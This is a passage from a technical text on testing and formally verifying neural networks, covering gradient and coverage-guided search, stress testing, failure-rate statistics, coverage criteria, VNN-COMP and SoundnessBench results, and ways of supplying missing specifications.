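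For example, the two-ReLU network from the section on verifiers computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, and the property y ≤ 0.4 is false. Let L = y and η = 0.2. Starting from x = 0.1, the gradient is 1, so the search moves to 0.3 and then to 0.5, where y = 0.5 violates the property. Starting from x = −0.5, the search never moves, because both ReLUs are inactive and the gradient is zero. Testers therefore usually restart from several random points, but a counterexample may still exist even if every restart fails.

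DeepXplore follows the gradient of a more complicated function. It starts from a seed that all the networks put in the same class c, and it picks one network, j, at random. It then changes x to increase

Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x) + λ₂ · g(x),

where Fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to class c, and the sum covers every network except j. Raising the sum keeps the other networks confident in c, while lowering Fⱼ(x) pushes network j towards a different answer. For example, suppose two networks both give "car" a probability of 0.9. With λ₁ = 1, the first two terms add up to 0. If the search lowers the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.3, they add up to 0.5, and network j probably no longer answers "car".

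The last term, g(x), is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Pei and colleagues included it because a search can inflate its count of failures by making tiny changes to one it has already found. In one experiment on digits, adding the term reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, but the altered images differed more from their seeds. They treated this difference as a measure of diversity, although images that differ greatly from their seeds can still resemble each other.

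A plain gradient step changes every pixel by a different amount, which may produce a picture no camera would take. DeepXplore therefore restricts the step. It imitates a change in lighting by averaging the gradient and making all pixels brighter or darker by the same amount, and it imitates dirt on the lens by adding small black rectangles. For Android apps, it only adds entries to the file that lists the app's permissions and parts, so the app keeps working.

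#### Looking for new neuron activity

Some input changes, such as a Photoshop rain effect, have no usable gradient. A tester can then use fuzzing, which changes inputs at random. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps the changed inputs that run a new part of the program and changes them further.

In ordinary software testing, an input usually counts as reaching a new part of the program if it runs a line of code that no earlier test has run. This measure does not help with neural networks, because almost every input runs the same code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran all the code of each of their 15 networks but activated at most 34% of the neurons. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. *RobOT* describes a later tool, DeepHunter, as a fuzzer that uses several finer coverage measures.

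DeepTest combines changes to a picture as follows.

1. Take a picture and pick two changes at random, such as a small rotation and a blur, each with a random strength.
2. Apply both changes and run the network on the result.
3. If the new picture activates neurons that no earlier picture did, keep it as a test and as a new starting picture. In later attempts on the same starting picture, reuse the kinds of change that worked, one at a time, each paired with another kind picked at random.
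4. After a set number of failed attempts, move on to the next picture.

Tian and colleagues compared this search with applying each change separately at ten strengths. Applying the changes separately to 100 images produced 7,000 new ones, which activated 75% of the neurons in one part of a steering network. The guided search activated 88% with 254 images. This comparison shows that the search is good at raising coverage, but not that it finds more faults.

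#### Lowering a safety margin

A rule for the whole system can guide the search as well as judge the result. Suppose a car must always stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle. The safety margin of a run is the smallest value that

distance − 2

reaches at any moment. A negative margin means the run broke the rule.

| Closest approach | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 m | 1.1 | safe |
| 2.3 m | 0.3 | safe |
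| 1.6 m | −0.4 | failure |

If a tester recorded only whether each run was safe, the first two rows would look the same. The margin shows that the second run came closer to failure, so the next run can start from similar conditions. An optimiser repeats this, varying speeds, positions or other settings to make the margin as low as possible. It needs only the simulator's results, so it works even when the tester can't inspect the network.

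If a system has to meet two requirements at once, its margin is the smaller of the two individual margins. The tester has to choose scales that make the two comparable, because the tester cannot tell from margins of 0.5 metres and 3 degrees which requirement is closer to failing.

The margin is a good guide only if it changes gradually. When a classifier suddenly stops recognising an obstacle, the margin can drop from well above zero to far below it, and the margins of nearby runs may not show that a failure is close.

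#### Preferring likely failures

A search for the lowest margin may find a collision that is very unlikely to happen, such as one that requires a distance sensor to make its largest possible error every second, always in the most harmful direction. Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are more likely to happen. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

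In adaptive stress testing, a program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or another driver's braking, while the system under test responds as usual. For each disturbance, the program receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, a negative number that is closer to zero for more likely disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the program also receives a large penalty, which increases with how far the run was from failing. The program therefore learns to cause failures through the most likely disturbances it can find.

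For example, suppose two runs both end in a collision after three disturbances. In the first, each disturbance has a probability of 0.2, so the run has a probability of 0.008. In the second, two disturbances have a probability of 0.9 and one has a probability of 0.001, so the run has a probability of 0.00081. The logarithms of the disturbance probabilities add up to about −4.8 for the first run and −7.1 for the second. The program therefore ranks the first run higher, because it is about ten times as likely.

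These rewards depend on the tester's estimate of how likely each disturbance is, and a poor estimate will direct the search to the wrong failures. The program may also settle on one kind of failure and miss a more likely one. The probability of a single path is a poor guide to how often the system fails overall, because many other paths may end in failure too.

#### Learning from weaker versions

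Some tests show only whether the network failed, such as whether a robot fell over, and not how close it came to failing. If failures are also rare, there is almost nothing to guide the search. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solved this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by learning from earlier versions of the same network, which fail more often.

While training the network, the researchers recorded each run's starting conditions, the stage of training and whether the run failed. They then trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from these records. To test the first network after training, they drew many starting conditions at random, scored them all with the predictor, and ran the simulation only from the one with the highest score. They repeated this until they found a failure. This saves time because the predictor takes much less computation to run than the simulation.

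The method was tested on networks that drive a simulated car, where hitting a wall counts as a failure, and on networks that keep a simulated humanoid standing. The table gives medians over five networks for each task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
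| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, with predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. These figures are fairer for a tester who wants only one failure. Training the humanoid network took fewer than 300,000 runs, but random testing would have needed more than 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

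Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing. For one humanoid network, however, it found none, although random testing later did. The network had apparently learned to handle those starting conditions without becoming safe in general.

The predictor can also help estimate how often a network fails, which targeted testing usually can't do. Uesato and colleagues corrected for the search's bias towards dangerous inputs by weighting each failure. If the search is ten times as likely as random sampling to choose a given start, a failure from that start counts as a tenth of a failure. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, the method needed 750 runs for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid,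 it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000.

The approach assumes that the finished network fails in similar ways to its weaker versions. If the predictor gives low scores to dangerous starting conditions, the search will rarely try them, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low. The correction also requires the tester to know how often each starting condition occurs in use. A simulator's design sets these frequencies, but an engineer has to estimate them for a real road.

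### A braking system, searched in two parts

Testing a whole car, including its camera, means searching an enormous number of possible inputs. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) studied an emergency brake whose camera takes colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels, which allows 256 to the power of 1.8 million different pictures. The researchers made the search manageable by analysing the car and the image classifier separately and then combining the results.

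In their simulation, the car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 metres away, at an initial speed of up to 40 miles per hour. Radar measures the distance within 30 metres. Beyond that range, the brakes depend on the classifier to recognise the vehicle and switch the system into a warning mode. The distance must stay above zero, so the safety margin is the smallest distance during the run, which is negative if the simulated car drives through the obstacle.

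#### Finding where the classifier matters

Dreossi and colleagues first replaced the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, so the search had to vary only the starting speed and distance. Some combinations still ended in a collision because the car started too fast and too close. A better classifier would not prevent these system failures.

Dreossi and colleagues then repeated the search with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong. Some combinations were still safe, for example because the radar detected the obstacle in time. They use the term "region of uncertainty" for the combinations that are safe with a perfect classifier but unsafe with one that is always wrong. A real classifier's mistakes can cause a collision only in this region, so the rest of the search could ignore all other combinations.

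#### Finding pictures that fool the classifier

To search the pictures, Dreossi and colleagues described each one by three numbers between 0 and 1:

- the other vehicle's position across the road, from left to right,
- its distance from the camera,
- the brightness of the picture.

A program turned any three such numbers into a picture of a car on a desert road. Two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, then classified the pictures generated from 1,000 points spread evenly over the possible combinations. Even spacing matters because random points leave gaps that can hide a small cluster of errors.

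They then filled in the space between the points to get a simple map of where each classifier fails. The map's results differed from AlexNet's on about 9% of 300 further random pictures and from Inception-v3's on about 17%. A failure on the map may therefore not be a real failure, so the final simulation has to use the real classifier.

The map showed that AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss cars in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included too few pictures of cars in that position.

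#### Combining the two

The region of uncertainty includes a start at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres (0.2 on the picture scale). The map for AlexNet shows failures at that distance when the picture is dark and the car is near the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues therefore simulated this start with a matching picture, and the car crashed. The table lists this and several related runs, all with a brightness of 0.2.

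| Speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Position across the road | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | middle | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | middle | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | far right | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | middle | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | far left | 12.41 |

At 27 miles per hour and a starting distance of 45 metres, moving the other vehicle to the right turned a crash into a stop with 9 metres to spare. Speed and starting distance were the same in both runs, so the classifier's mistake caused the collision. This is also an example of a margin that jumps. A search that varied only speed and distance, with the vehicle always on the right, might never have found the collision.

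Some other candidates turned out to be harmless. At 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, for example, the simulated car stopped with almost 10 metres to spare.

The search also found a picture that Inception-v3 misclassified in the middle of a cluster that it otherwise classified correctly. The picture corresponds to a distance of 4.88 metres, where the brake uses radar and ignores the classifier, so the mistake had no effect on whether the car crashed. A test of the classifier alone would have counted it the same as the errors that caused collisions.

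#### Limits of the example

The map covers only one car on one desert road and varies only three features, so it can't be used to find out that a classifier fails on motorcycles or in snow. Dreossi and colleagues also had to define by hand how a distance in metres corresponds to a picture. AlexNet and Inception-v3 were general image classifiers trained on everyday photographs, so these collisions are weak evidence about how cars on sale brake.

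Dreossi and colleagues also tested a brake in a different driving simulator, using a small network they had trained to recognise cows on the road. The network was 95% accurate on pictures held out from training. They varied each cow's position and angle and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of pictures that the network misclassified. When they ran the simulator with the misclassified pictures, the car usually hit the cow. They did not test either brake on a real car.

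## What follows when testing finds no failure?

A component that produces no wrong outputs on thousands of test inputs may still fail on another input, so the tester has to decide how strongly the result supports the component's safety. The result may justify a numerical limit on the failure rate. The tester may also consider how much of the network the tests exercised and how reliably the search finds failures that are known to exist.

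### A limit on the failure rate

Let p be the probability that the component fails on an input drawn at random from its real operation. It passes one such test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of a clean result drops to 5%:

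(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a full set of tests would find no failures less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely a high failure rate seemed before the tests.

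Random testing can set a correct upper limit on the failure rate and still miss a serious fault. In one of Bak and Tran's simulation settings, the collision-avoidance networks allowed about one collision in 21 million random encounters. At that rate, about 93% of batches of 1.5 million encounters would contain no collision. A tester who ran one such batch could correctly conclude that collisions occur in fewer than two encounters per million, but the backward search found collisions in that setting.

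The calculation also requires independent tests. A camera that takes 30 frames per second records three million frames in about 28 hours. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so these three million frames provide much less evidence than three million separate scenes would.

The 3/n limit on the true failure rate also depends on the oracle recognising every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. A person acting as the oracle and spending ten seconds on each output would need more than 8,000 hours to judge three million outputs.

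If a test fails and the developers retrain the network, they have to restart their count of passed tests, because the earlier passes came from a different network. They also need new inputs, because the retrained network may have learned to handle only the old ones, as one of Uesato and colleagues' humanoid networks apparently had.

#### Very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of the most critical systems. In aviation, the target can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

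They also considered two ways around this. One is to track how the failure rate falls as developers fix bugs, and extrapolate the trend. But checking that the trend continues down to one failure in a billion hours would require running the test the extrapolation was meant to replace.

The other approach is to run several separately written programs and rely on them not to fail together. If two programs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing per hour, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if one program also fails in just 1% of the hours when the other fails, that chance is 1 in 10 million, a thousand times higher. Experiments had already shown that separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would again take far too many tests.

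This argument applies to black-box testing. Many components do not need such a low failure rate, and establishing a limit of one failure in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests, which is often practical. Engineers can also combine tests with other evidence, such as a proof about part of the inputs. That evidence is harder to get for a neural network than for ordinary software, because engineers cannot review a network's weights the way they would review a program's logic.

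#### When operation changes

The limit on the failure rate applies only to the mix of situations from which the tester drew the inputs. Suppose a pedestrian detector passes three million tests, 2% of them at night, and its owner then uses it at night half the time. Night scenes are now 25 times as common. If all the remaining failures happen at night, the limit rises from 1 to 25 failures per million.

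If no situation becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate rises by a factor of at most k. But if the detector operates in snow for the first time, no finite k applies, and the old tests give no useful bound on the new failure rate.

#### Why targeted tests need a different calculation

Uesato and colleagues corrected for the bias of a targeted search by weighting each failure. This method, importance sampling, requires the tester to know how likely the search was to pick each input. The weight is

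w = (probability of the input in operation) / (probability that the search picks it),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose the detector never fails by day and fails in one out of 1,000 night scenes. If 2% of operation is at night, the true failure rate is 20 per million scenes. A tester sampling scenes as they occur in operation would need about 50,000 tests per failure. A tester who picks night scenes half the time needs about 2,000. After 20,000 tests, this second tester expects to see ten failures, each with a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 to correct for the extra night scenes. The estimate is then 10 × 0.04 / 20,000, which equals the true rate of 20 per million.

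Importance sampling is less useful when the search finds no failure. The weighted sum is then zero, which doesn't show how high the true rate could be. The tester can still calculate an upper limit on the true rate by multiplying 3/n by the largest weight. In this example, day scenes have the largest weight, 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, so the limit is almost 6/n. This is about twice the limit for random sampling, because the search ran only about half as many tests by day, when the detector is used most.

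The largest weight is always at least 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 both in operation and in the search. So a targeted search that finds no failure cannot give a smaller limit this way than a random search that finds none. To justify a smaller limit, the tester would need a further reason to believe that failures are concentrated where they searched.

Many targeted searches don't allow even this calculation. A gradient search moves from one input to the next, and the tester usually cannot say how likely it was to reach any particular input. A thousand clean results from such a search don't prove that no failure exists, and how strong they are as evidence depends on how good the search is at finding failures.

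### Coverage

A test cannot reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs, so software testers measure how much of the code their tests run. The equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate.

High neuron coverage can be easy to reach. The earlier example has two ReLUs, r = ReLU(x) and s = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the output is y = r − s. Suppose the requirement is y ≥ 0.3 for every x between −1 and 1. The single test x = 1 activates both neurons and gives y = 0.5, so neuron coverage is 100% and the test passes. But the requirement fails for every x below 0.3, which is 65% of the range.

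A finer criterion is k-multisection neuron coverage. The tester records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, then divides each neuron's range into k equal sections. Coverage is the share of all sections that at least one test reaches. In the example, r ranges from 0 to 1 and s from 0 to 0.5. With k = 2, the tests x = 1 and x = 0.4 reach both halves of both ranges. They give y = 0.5 and y = 0.4, so coverage is again 100% with no failure found. With k = 10, full coverage would require a test where r is below 0.1, and that test would expose the failure.

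A finer division can help, but it still treats each neuron separately. A failure may depend on a combination of values in many neurons, even if each value is ordinary on its own. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) points out that, in ordinary software, code coverage relies on the assumption that inputs which run the same code tend to pass or fail together. Adversarial examples break this assumption for neural networks, because two nearly identical pictures can get different answers.

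#### Does higher coverage go with more faults found?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on natural images. Because many misclassified images may have the same cause, they grouped similar ones into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault.

To check this method, they took each of the ten largest clusters in turn and retrained two networks on the original training data plus 85% of the pictures in that cluster. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the cluster's remaining pictures, compared with 28% and 30% of the pictures in other clusters. The clusters therefore match separate faults reasonably well, but imperfectly.

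They then drew 60 random test sets at each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures, and measured whether sets with higher coverage also revealed more faults. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together, and 0 means no relation. The table gives the range of correlations across five set sizes for four of their five networks.

| Measure | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
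|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.29 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 | 0.39 |

For each coverage measure, only two of the 20 correlations were statistically significant, not far from the one in 20 expected by chance. The study's 60 test sets were enough to detect a strong relation, but possibly not a weak one.

Geometric diversity measures how different the pictures are from one another. A separate image network turns each picture into a list of features, and the measure is the volume that these lists span, so the tester doesn't have to run the component. Geometric diversity did better than coverage, but its correlation of 0.3 is still weak and accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in rank.

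Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found no significant correlation between coverage and misclassified natural inputs. Those studies did find a correlation when the test sets contained adversarial examples, possibly because attacks push neurons to unusual values, which would raise both coverage and the number of failures. Another cited study found that retraining networks on inputs that raise coverage did not make them more robust to attacks.

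#### Measuring whole layers

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accept that the earlier criteria work badly and attribute this to how those criteria treat neurons. A neuron whose output is below the threshold still affects the network's answer, whereas a line of code that never runs does not affect a program's. The outputs of neurons in the same layer also tend to rise and fall together. They therefore propose Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures each layer as a whole and uses no thresholds.

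NLC is based on covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities vary together. The value for a layer with m neurons is the average absolute covariance over all m² pairs, where pairing a neuron with itself gives the variance of its output. NLC is the sum of these values over all layers. A higher total means that the tests produced more widely spread activity.

To compare NLC with other criteria, Yuan and colleagues built test sets that they could rank by diversity. In one experiment, they tested a network that judges whether film reviews are positive. The most diverse set was 17,500 real reviews. They made two others by shuffling the words of 100 reviews, one as large as the real set and one ten times as large. NLC ranked the three sets as expected, with increases over the training data of 1,280 for the real reviews, 133 for the larger shuffled set and 11 for the smaller one. Neuron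 coverage was highest for the larger shuffled set at all three thresholds tested, and so was k-multisection coverage at all three values of k. Yuan and colleagues also report that searches guided by NLC find more errors, and more varied ones.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC measures coverage. Coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests, but variance can. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

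Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating NLC only when the value rises, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tests that give 5 and −5 come first, the value rises to 25 and then to 62.5. In the opposite order, it reaches 100 and stays there. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. Threshold criteria don't have this problem, because a section counts as covered once any test has reached it.

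NLC has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to judge what share of the work is done or when to stop. Kim and colleagues also object to the ranked test sets, because a more diverse set does not necessarily have higher coverage. They agree that NLC can still help guide a search.

When testing finds no failure, these studies give little reason to treat high coverage as evidence that the component is safe. Low coverage may still be a useful sign that the tests were too similar.

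### How often do searches miss a failure?

Another way to judge a search that found no failure is to run the same kind of search on problems that a complete verifier has settled. VNN-COMP 2026 allows this comparison because two entrants rely largely on search.

SuperSimple runs projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample before it tries to prove a property with simple bounds. SobolBox relies on sampling and optimisation. It spreads its samples evenly over the permitted inputs and doesn't use the network's weights.

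Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples, SuperSimple found 1,007 and SobolBox found 355. These totals are not directly comparable, because the organisers count results on 24 benchmarks for α,β-CROWN, 17 for SuperSimple and 11 for SobolBox. SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,087) on the benchmarks where SuperSimple had results. SobolBox found 43% as many as α,β-CROWN (827) on the benchmarks where SobolBox had results.

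| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| Handwritten digits and other small images (CORA) | 127 | 126 | – |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 | – |
| Power-grid planning | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Excluding the sentence classifiers lowers SuperSimple's share from 93% to 81% and raises SobolBox's from 43% to 92%. These classifiers have 30 inputs, compared with five for the collision-avoidance networks, and evenly spread samples become sparse as the number of inputs grows. That can't fully explain SobolBox's poor results on the classifiers, though, because it did well on some other networks with more inputs.

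The logic puzzles are especially informative because their answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT problems, half of them solvable, and turned them into networks much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The 50 solvable problems produce false properties, and SuperSimple's search failed to find a counterexample for 16 of them. A valid counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1, which is difficult for a search that moves in small steps. SobolBox, which has a special mode for such inputs, missed only one.

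These results also give a rough idea of how often a search that finds no failure has missed one. On the benchmarks where SuperSimple had results, α,β-CROWN proved more than 1,500 properties and found at least 80 counterexamples that SuperSimple missed. A tester relying on SuperSimple alone would have missed a failure in four or five of every 100 cases where the search found none.

This figure depends on the mix of problems and could be very different for another component. It also leaves out any counterexamples that α,β-CROWN missed too. Zhou, Shen and colleagues note in *SoundnessBench* (2024) that verifiers often run their own attack before starting the slower proof, so some of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples probably came from a better search rather than from proof.

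#### Planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch verifiers that report false proofs. They needed properties they knew to be false, but whose counterexamples an attack would not find.

1. Generate random inputs with random labels, and set a distance within which the label should stay the same.
2. For half of these inputs, pick a point near the edge of the permitted region and give it the wrong label.
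3. Train the network to give the wrong answer at the planted point by a small margin, and the right answer on every input that an attack finds. The training keeps using the inputs from the last 300 rounds of attacks, so that the network does not forget them.
4. Attack the finished network with projected gradient descent, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second tool that combines several attacks. Keep only the planted counterexamples for which all these attacks fail.

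Of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 small networks, 206 remained hidden. On one of these networks, a search of up to five million gradient steps around a single input can therefore miss a failure that exists.

Part of the reason is that the planted counterexamples are so close to inputs the networks classify correctly. On the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured this, changing each input value by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to turn a planted counterexample into a correctly classified input. The permitted changes were 0.5 for one network and 0.2 for the other.

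The benchmark does not show how often attacks miss failures in ordinary networks, because the researchers trained the networks to defeat attacks and discarded every case in which an attack succeeded. If inputs arrive at random, failures this small may almost never occur in operation. They matter more when someone has planted them or when a requirement must hold for every input.

The four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested, some in several versions, also missed many of the counterexamples within the limit of 100 seconds per property. PyRAT found none. With its usual method of splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN found none on five of the nine types of network and at most 17.5% on the others. Splitting on inputs raised its rate to 65% on networks with sigmoid activations. A complete verifier that runs out of time at least returns "unknown", whereas a search that finds nothing does not show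 whether more time would help.

Some tools returned false proofs, which is worse than timing out. On two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace small patches of values with their averages, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both claimed to prove all ten false properties when they split on neurons. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which handled overlapping patches incorrectly, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake. The developers fixed it after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, returned false proofs for nearly all the properties with hidden counterexamples in two small vision transformers.

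SoundnessBench is now part of VNN-COMP. Kaulen and colleagues report that every property in the benchmark's 2025 edition was false. The 2026 edition mixed true and false properties in 60 instances on two new networks. SuperSimple's gradient search found no counterexamples, PyRAT found 7, Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, which may have helped it prepare, but Vibecheck, which a different team built, also found most of these counterexamples. The winner's only incorrect answer in the competition was on this benchmark.

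A verifier that passes SoundnessBench may still contain bugs, just as a component that passes its tests may still fail. Zhou and colleagues checked how large a bug has to be before the benchmark exposes it. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to randomly skip some of the new cases they created in each round of splitting, which makes their proofs invalid. On the four networks they tried, neither tool reported a false proof until it skipped at least 38% of the cases.

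## Can a missing specification be supplied?

Tests that find no failure still leave room for one. A proof would remove the doubt, but it needs a written property. For the pedestrian detector, that property would be

for every picture x that contains a pedestrian, the detector reports one.

A verifier cannot use a requirement about pedestrians unless "pedestrian" is defined as a condition on pixel values. That condition would have to include pedestrians of every size and posture, in any light, even when half hidden behind parked cars, and exclude statues and posters. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same point about stop signs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people use machine learning when they lack such a definition, but a verifier needs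 one to check the result.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing P. These differ in how many real pictures they cover and in what an engineer must assume to get from the proof to the sentence above.

### Labelled examples

The usual substitute for a missing specification is local robustness in a small region around each human-labelled picture. Distance from the picture is normally measured as the largest change to any single pixel, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

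Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this "data as specification" and argue that the regions are too small to cover new images. They measured distances in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For every digit, even the two most similar images differ in at least one pixel by well over 0.05, the largest change that VNN-COMP allowed in 2021. A verifier could therefore prove robustness around all 60,000 training images without covering a single test image.

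Larger regions do not solve the problem, because the property soon becomes false. Geng and colleagues give the example of a test image of a 1 and its closest training image. A change of 0.2 to the training image was enough to make a network classify it as an 8, and the test image is much further away than that. Any region around the training image large enough to include the test image would also include the misclassified one.

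The measure of distance causes much of this. Shifting a handwritten digit one pixel to the right turns some pixels from black to white, so the distance is close to its maximum of 1. An attacker can fool the network at a much smaller distance by changing every pixel slightly. So these proofs are useful against an attacker who can make only small changes, but they cover almost none of the natural variety in handwriting, let alone in pedestrians. The network may still classify the test images correctly, but the proofs do not apply to them.

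In return, the engineer only has to assume that the original picture is labeled correctly and that no permitted change alters the correct answer. Both assumptions are easy to accept when the changes are this small.

### Small camera movements

When a robot's camera moves, many pixels change at once by large amounts. A property can describe the movement instead of the pixels. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP does this for networks that recognise 20 kinds of object indoors. Its images are views of a dense 3D point cloud, so a program can compute what the camera would record from any nearby position.

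Ladner and colleagues give typical limits of 0.00001 metres for a shift along one axis and 0.00025 degrees for a rotation. These limits apply in both directions, so each proof covers a shift range 0.02 millimetres wide. Covering one centimetre of movement along one axis, for one object in one scene, would take 500 such proofs, and covering one degree of rotation would take 2,000.

The limits may be so small partly because of how the benchmark describes the movement. Its designers record the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier proves the answer for every picture whose pixels stay within those ranges. In a real movement the pixels change together, but the ranges also allow pictures that combine one pixel's value from the start of the movement with another's from the end, which no camera position would produce. The verifier therefore has to prove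 more than the physical requirement, and the excess grows with the size of the movement.

This substitute is closer to what an engineer cares about than a limit on each pixel, but it requires more trust, because the point cloud has to represent the room accurately and the program has to project it as a real camera would. The proof applies only to scenes for which someone has built a point cloud.

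### Pictures from an image generator

An image generator is a neural network that turns a few numbers into a picture. If the generator can produce the pictures the camera will take, P can be a condition on those few numbers.

The LinearizeNN benchmark in VNN-COMP applies this in three steps to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images.

1. Train a generator G to draw the camera's view when the aircraft is a distance p from the centre line and its heading is off by an angle θ. Two further inputs, z₁ and z₂, account for changes in the surroundings.
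2. Pass the generated picture to the controller C. Both are neural networks, so together they form one network, C(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂)), which has four inputs and about 203,000 parameters.
3. Write P as a range for each of the four inputs. The ranges for z₁ and z₂ run from −0.8 to 0.8.

The pixels are now internal values of the combined network, and P no longer refers to them. A verifier can divide the ranges of four inputs into small pieces, which is infeasible with thousands of pixels. The property can also be stated in terms of physical quantities, such as the aircraft's distance from the centre line. The property in LinearizeNN requires the steering command to stay within set margins of a simple linear function of the inputs. An engineer could then use the linear function, with its margins, in place of the network when analysing the aircraft's path.

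Ladner and colleagues describe two other benchmarks of this type. In one, the generator slants a fixed image of a digit, and the verifier checks that a classifier still recognises the digit at every slant within a certain range. In the other, the generator draws a vehicle at a specified distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the specified distance. But the two networks were trained together, so a proof shows only that they are consistent with each other. If the generator drew every vehicle too small and the second network had learned to estimate distance from these undersized vehicles, the property could hold even though the estimates would be wrong for real photographs.

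#### Scenes the generator cannot draw

A proof about C(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂)) covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained only on pictures of a dry, empty taxiway, it will probably never draw a wet surface or a parked aircraft, whatever the values of z₁ and z₂. A verifier could then prove the property for every value of the four inputs, and the controller might still steer off a wet taxiway. The proof would not reveal this problem, because the verifier cannot compare the generated pictures with the real world.

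Even in familiar scenes, hardly any real photograph will exactly match a generated one, because real photographs show cracks and tyre marks that four numbers cannot describe. This gap is smaller, but the engineer still has to assume that the controller treats the two kinds of image alike.

The generator can also make the opposite error and draw impossible scenes. A counterexample may then be a picture that no camera would take, and a person can see this by looking at it.

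One way to check a generator is to collect photographs not used to train it and, for each one, search for the four numbers that make the generator reproduce it most closely. If the best match for a photograph is poor, the generator is missing something. This check can't find omissions that don't appear in any of the collected photographs.

### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues use another neural network to define the inputs. To state that a car must brake for stop signs, they train a specification network g to recognise stop signs, and write

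if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate",

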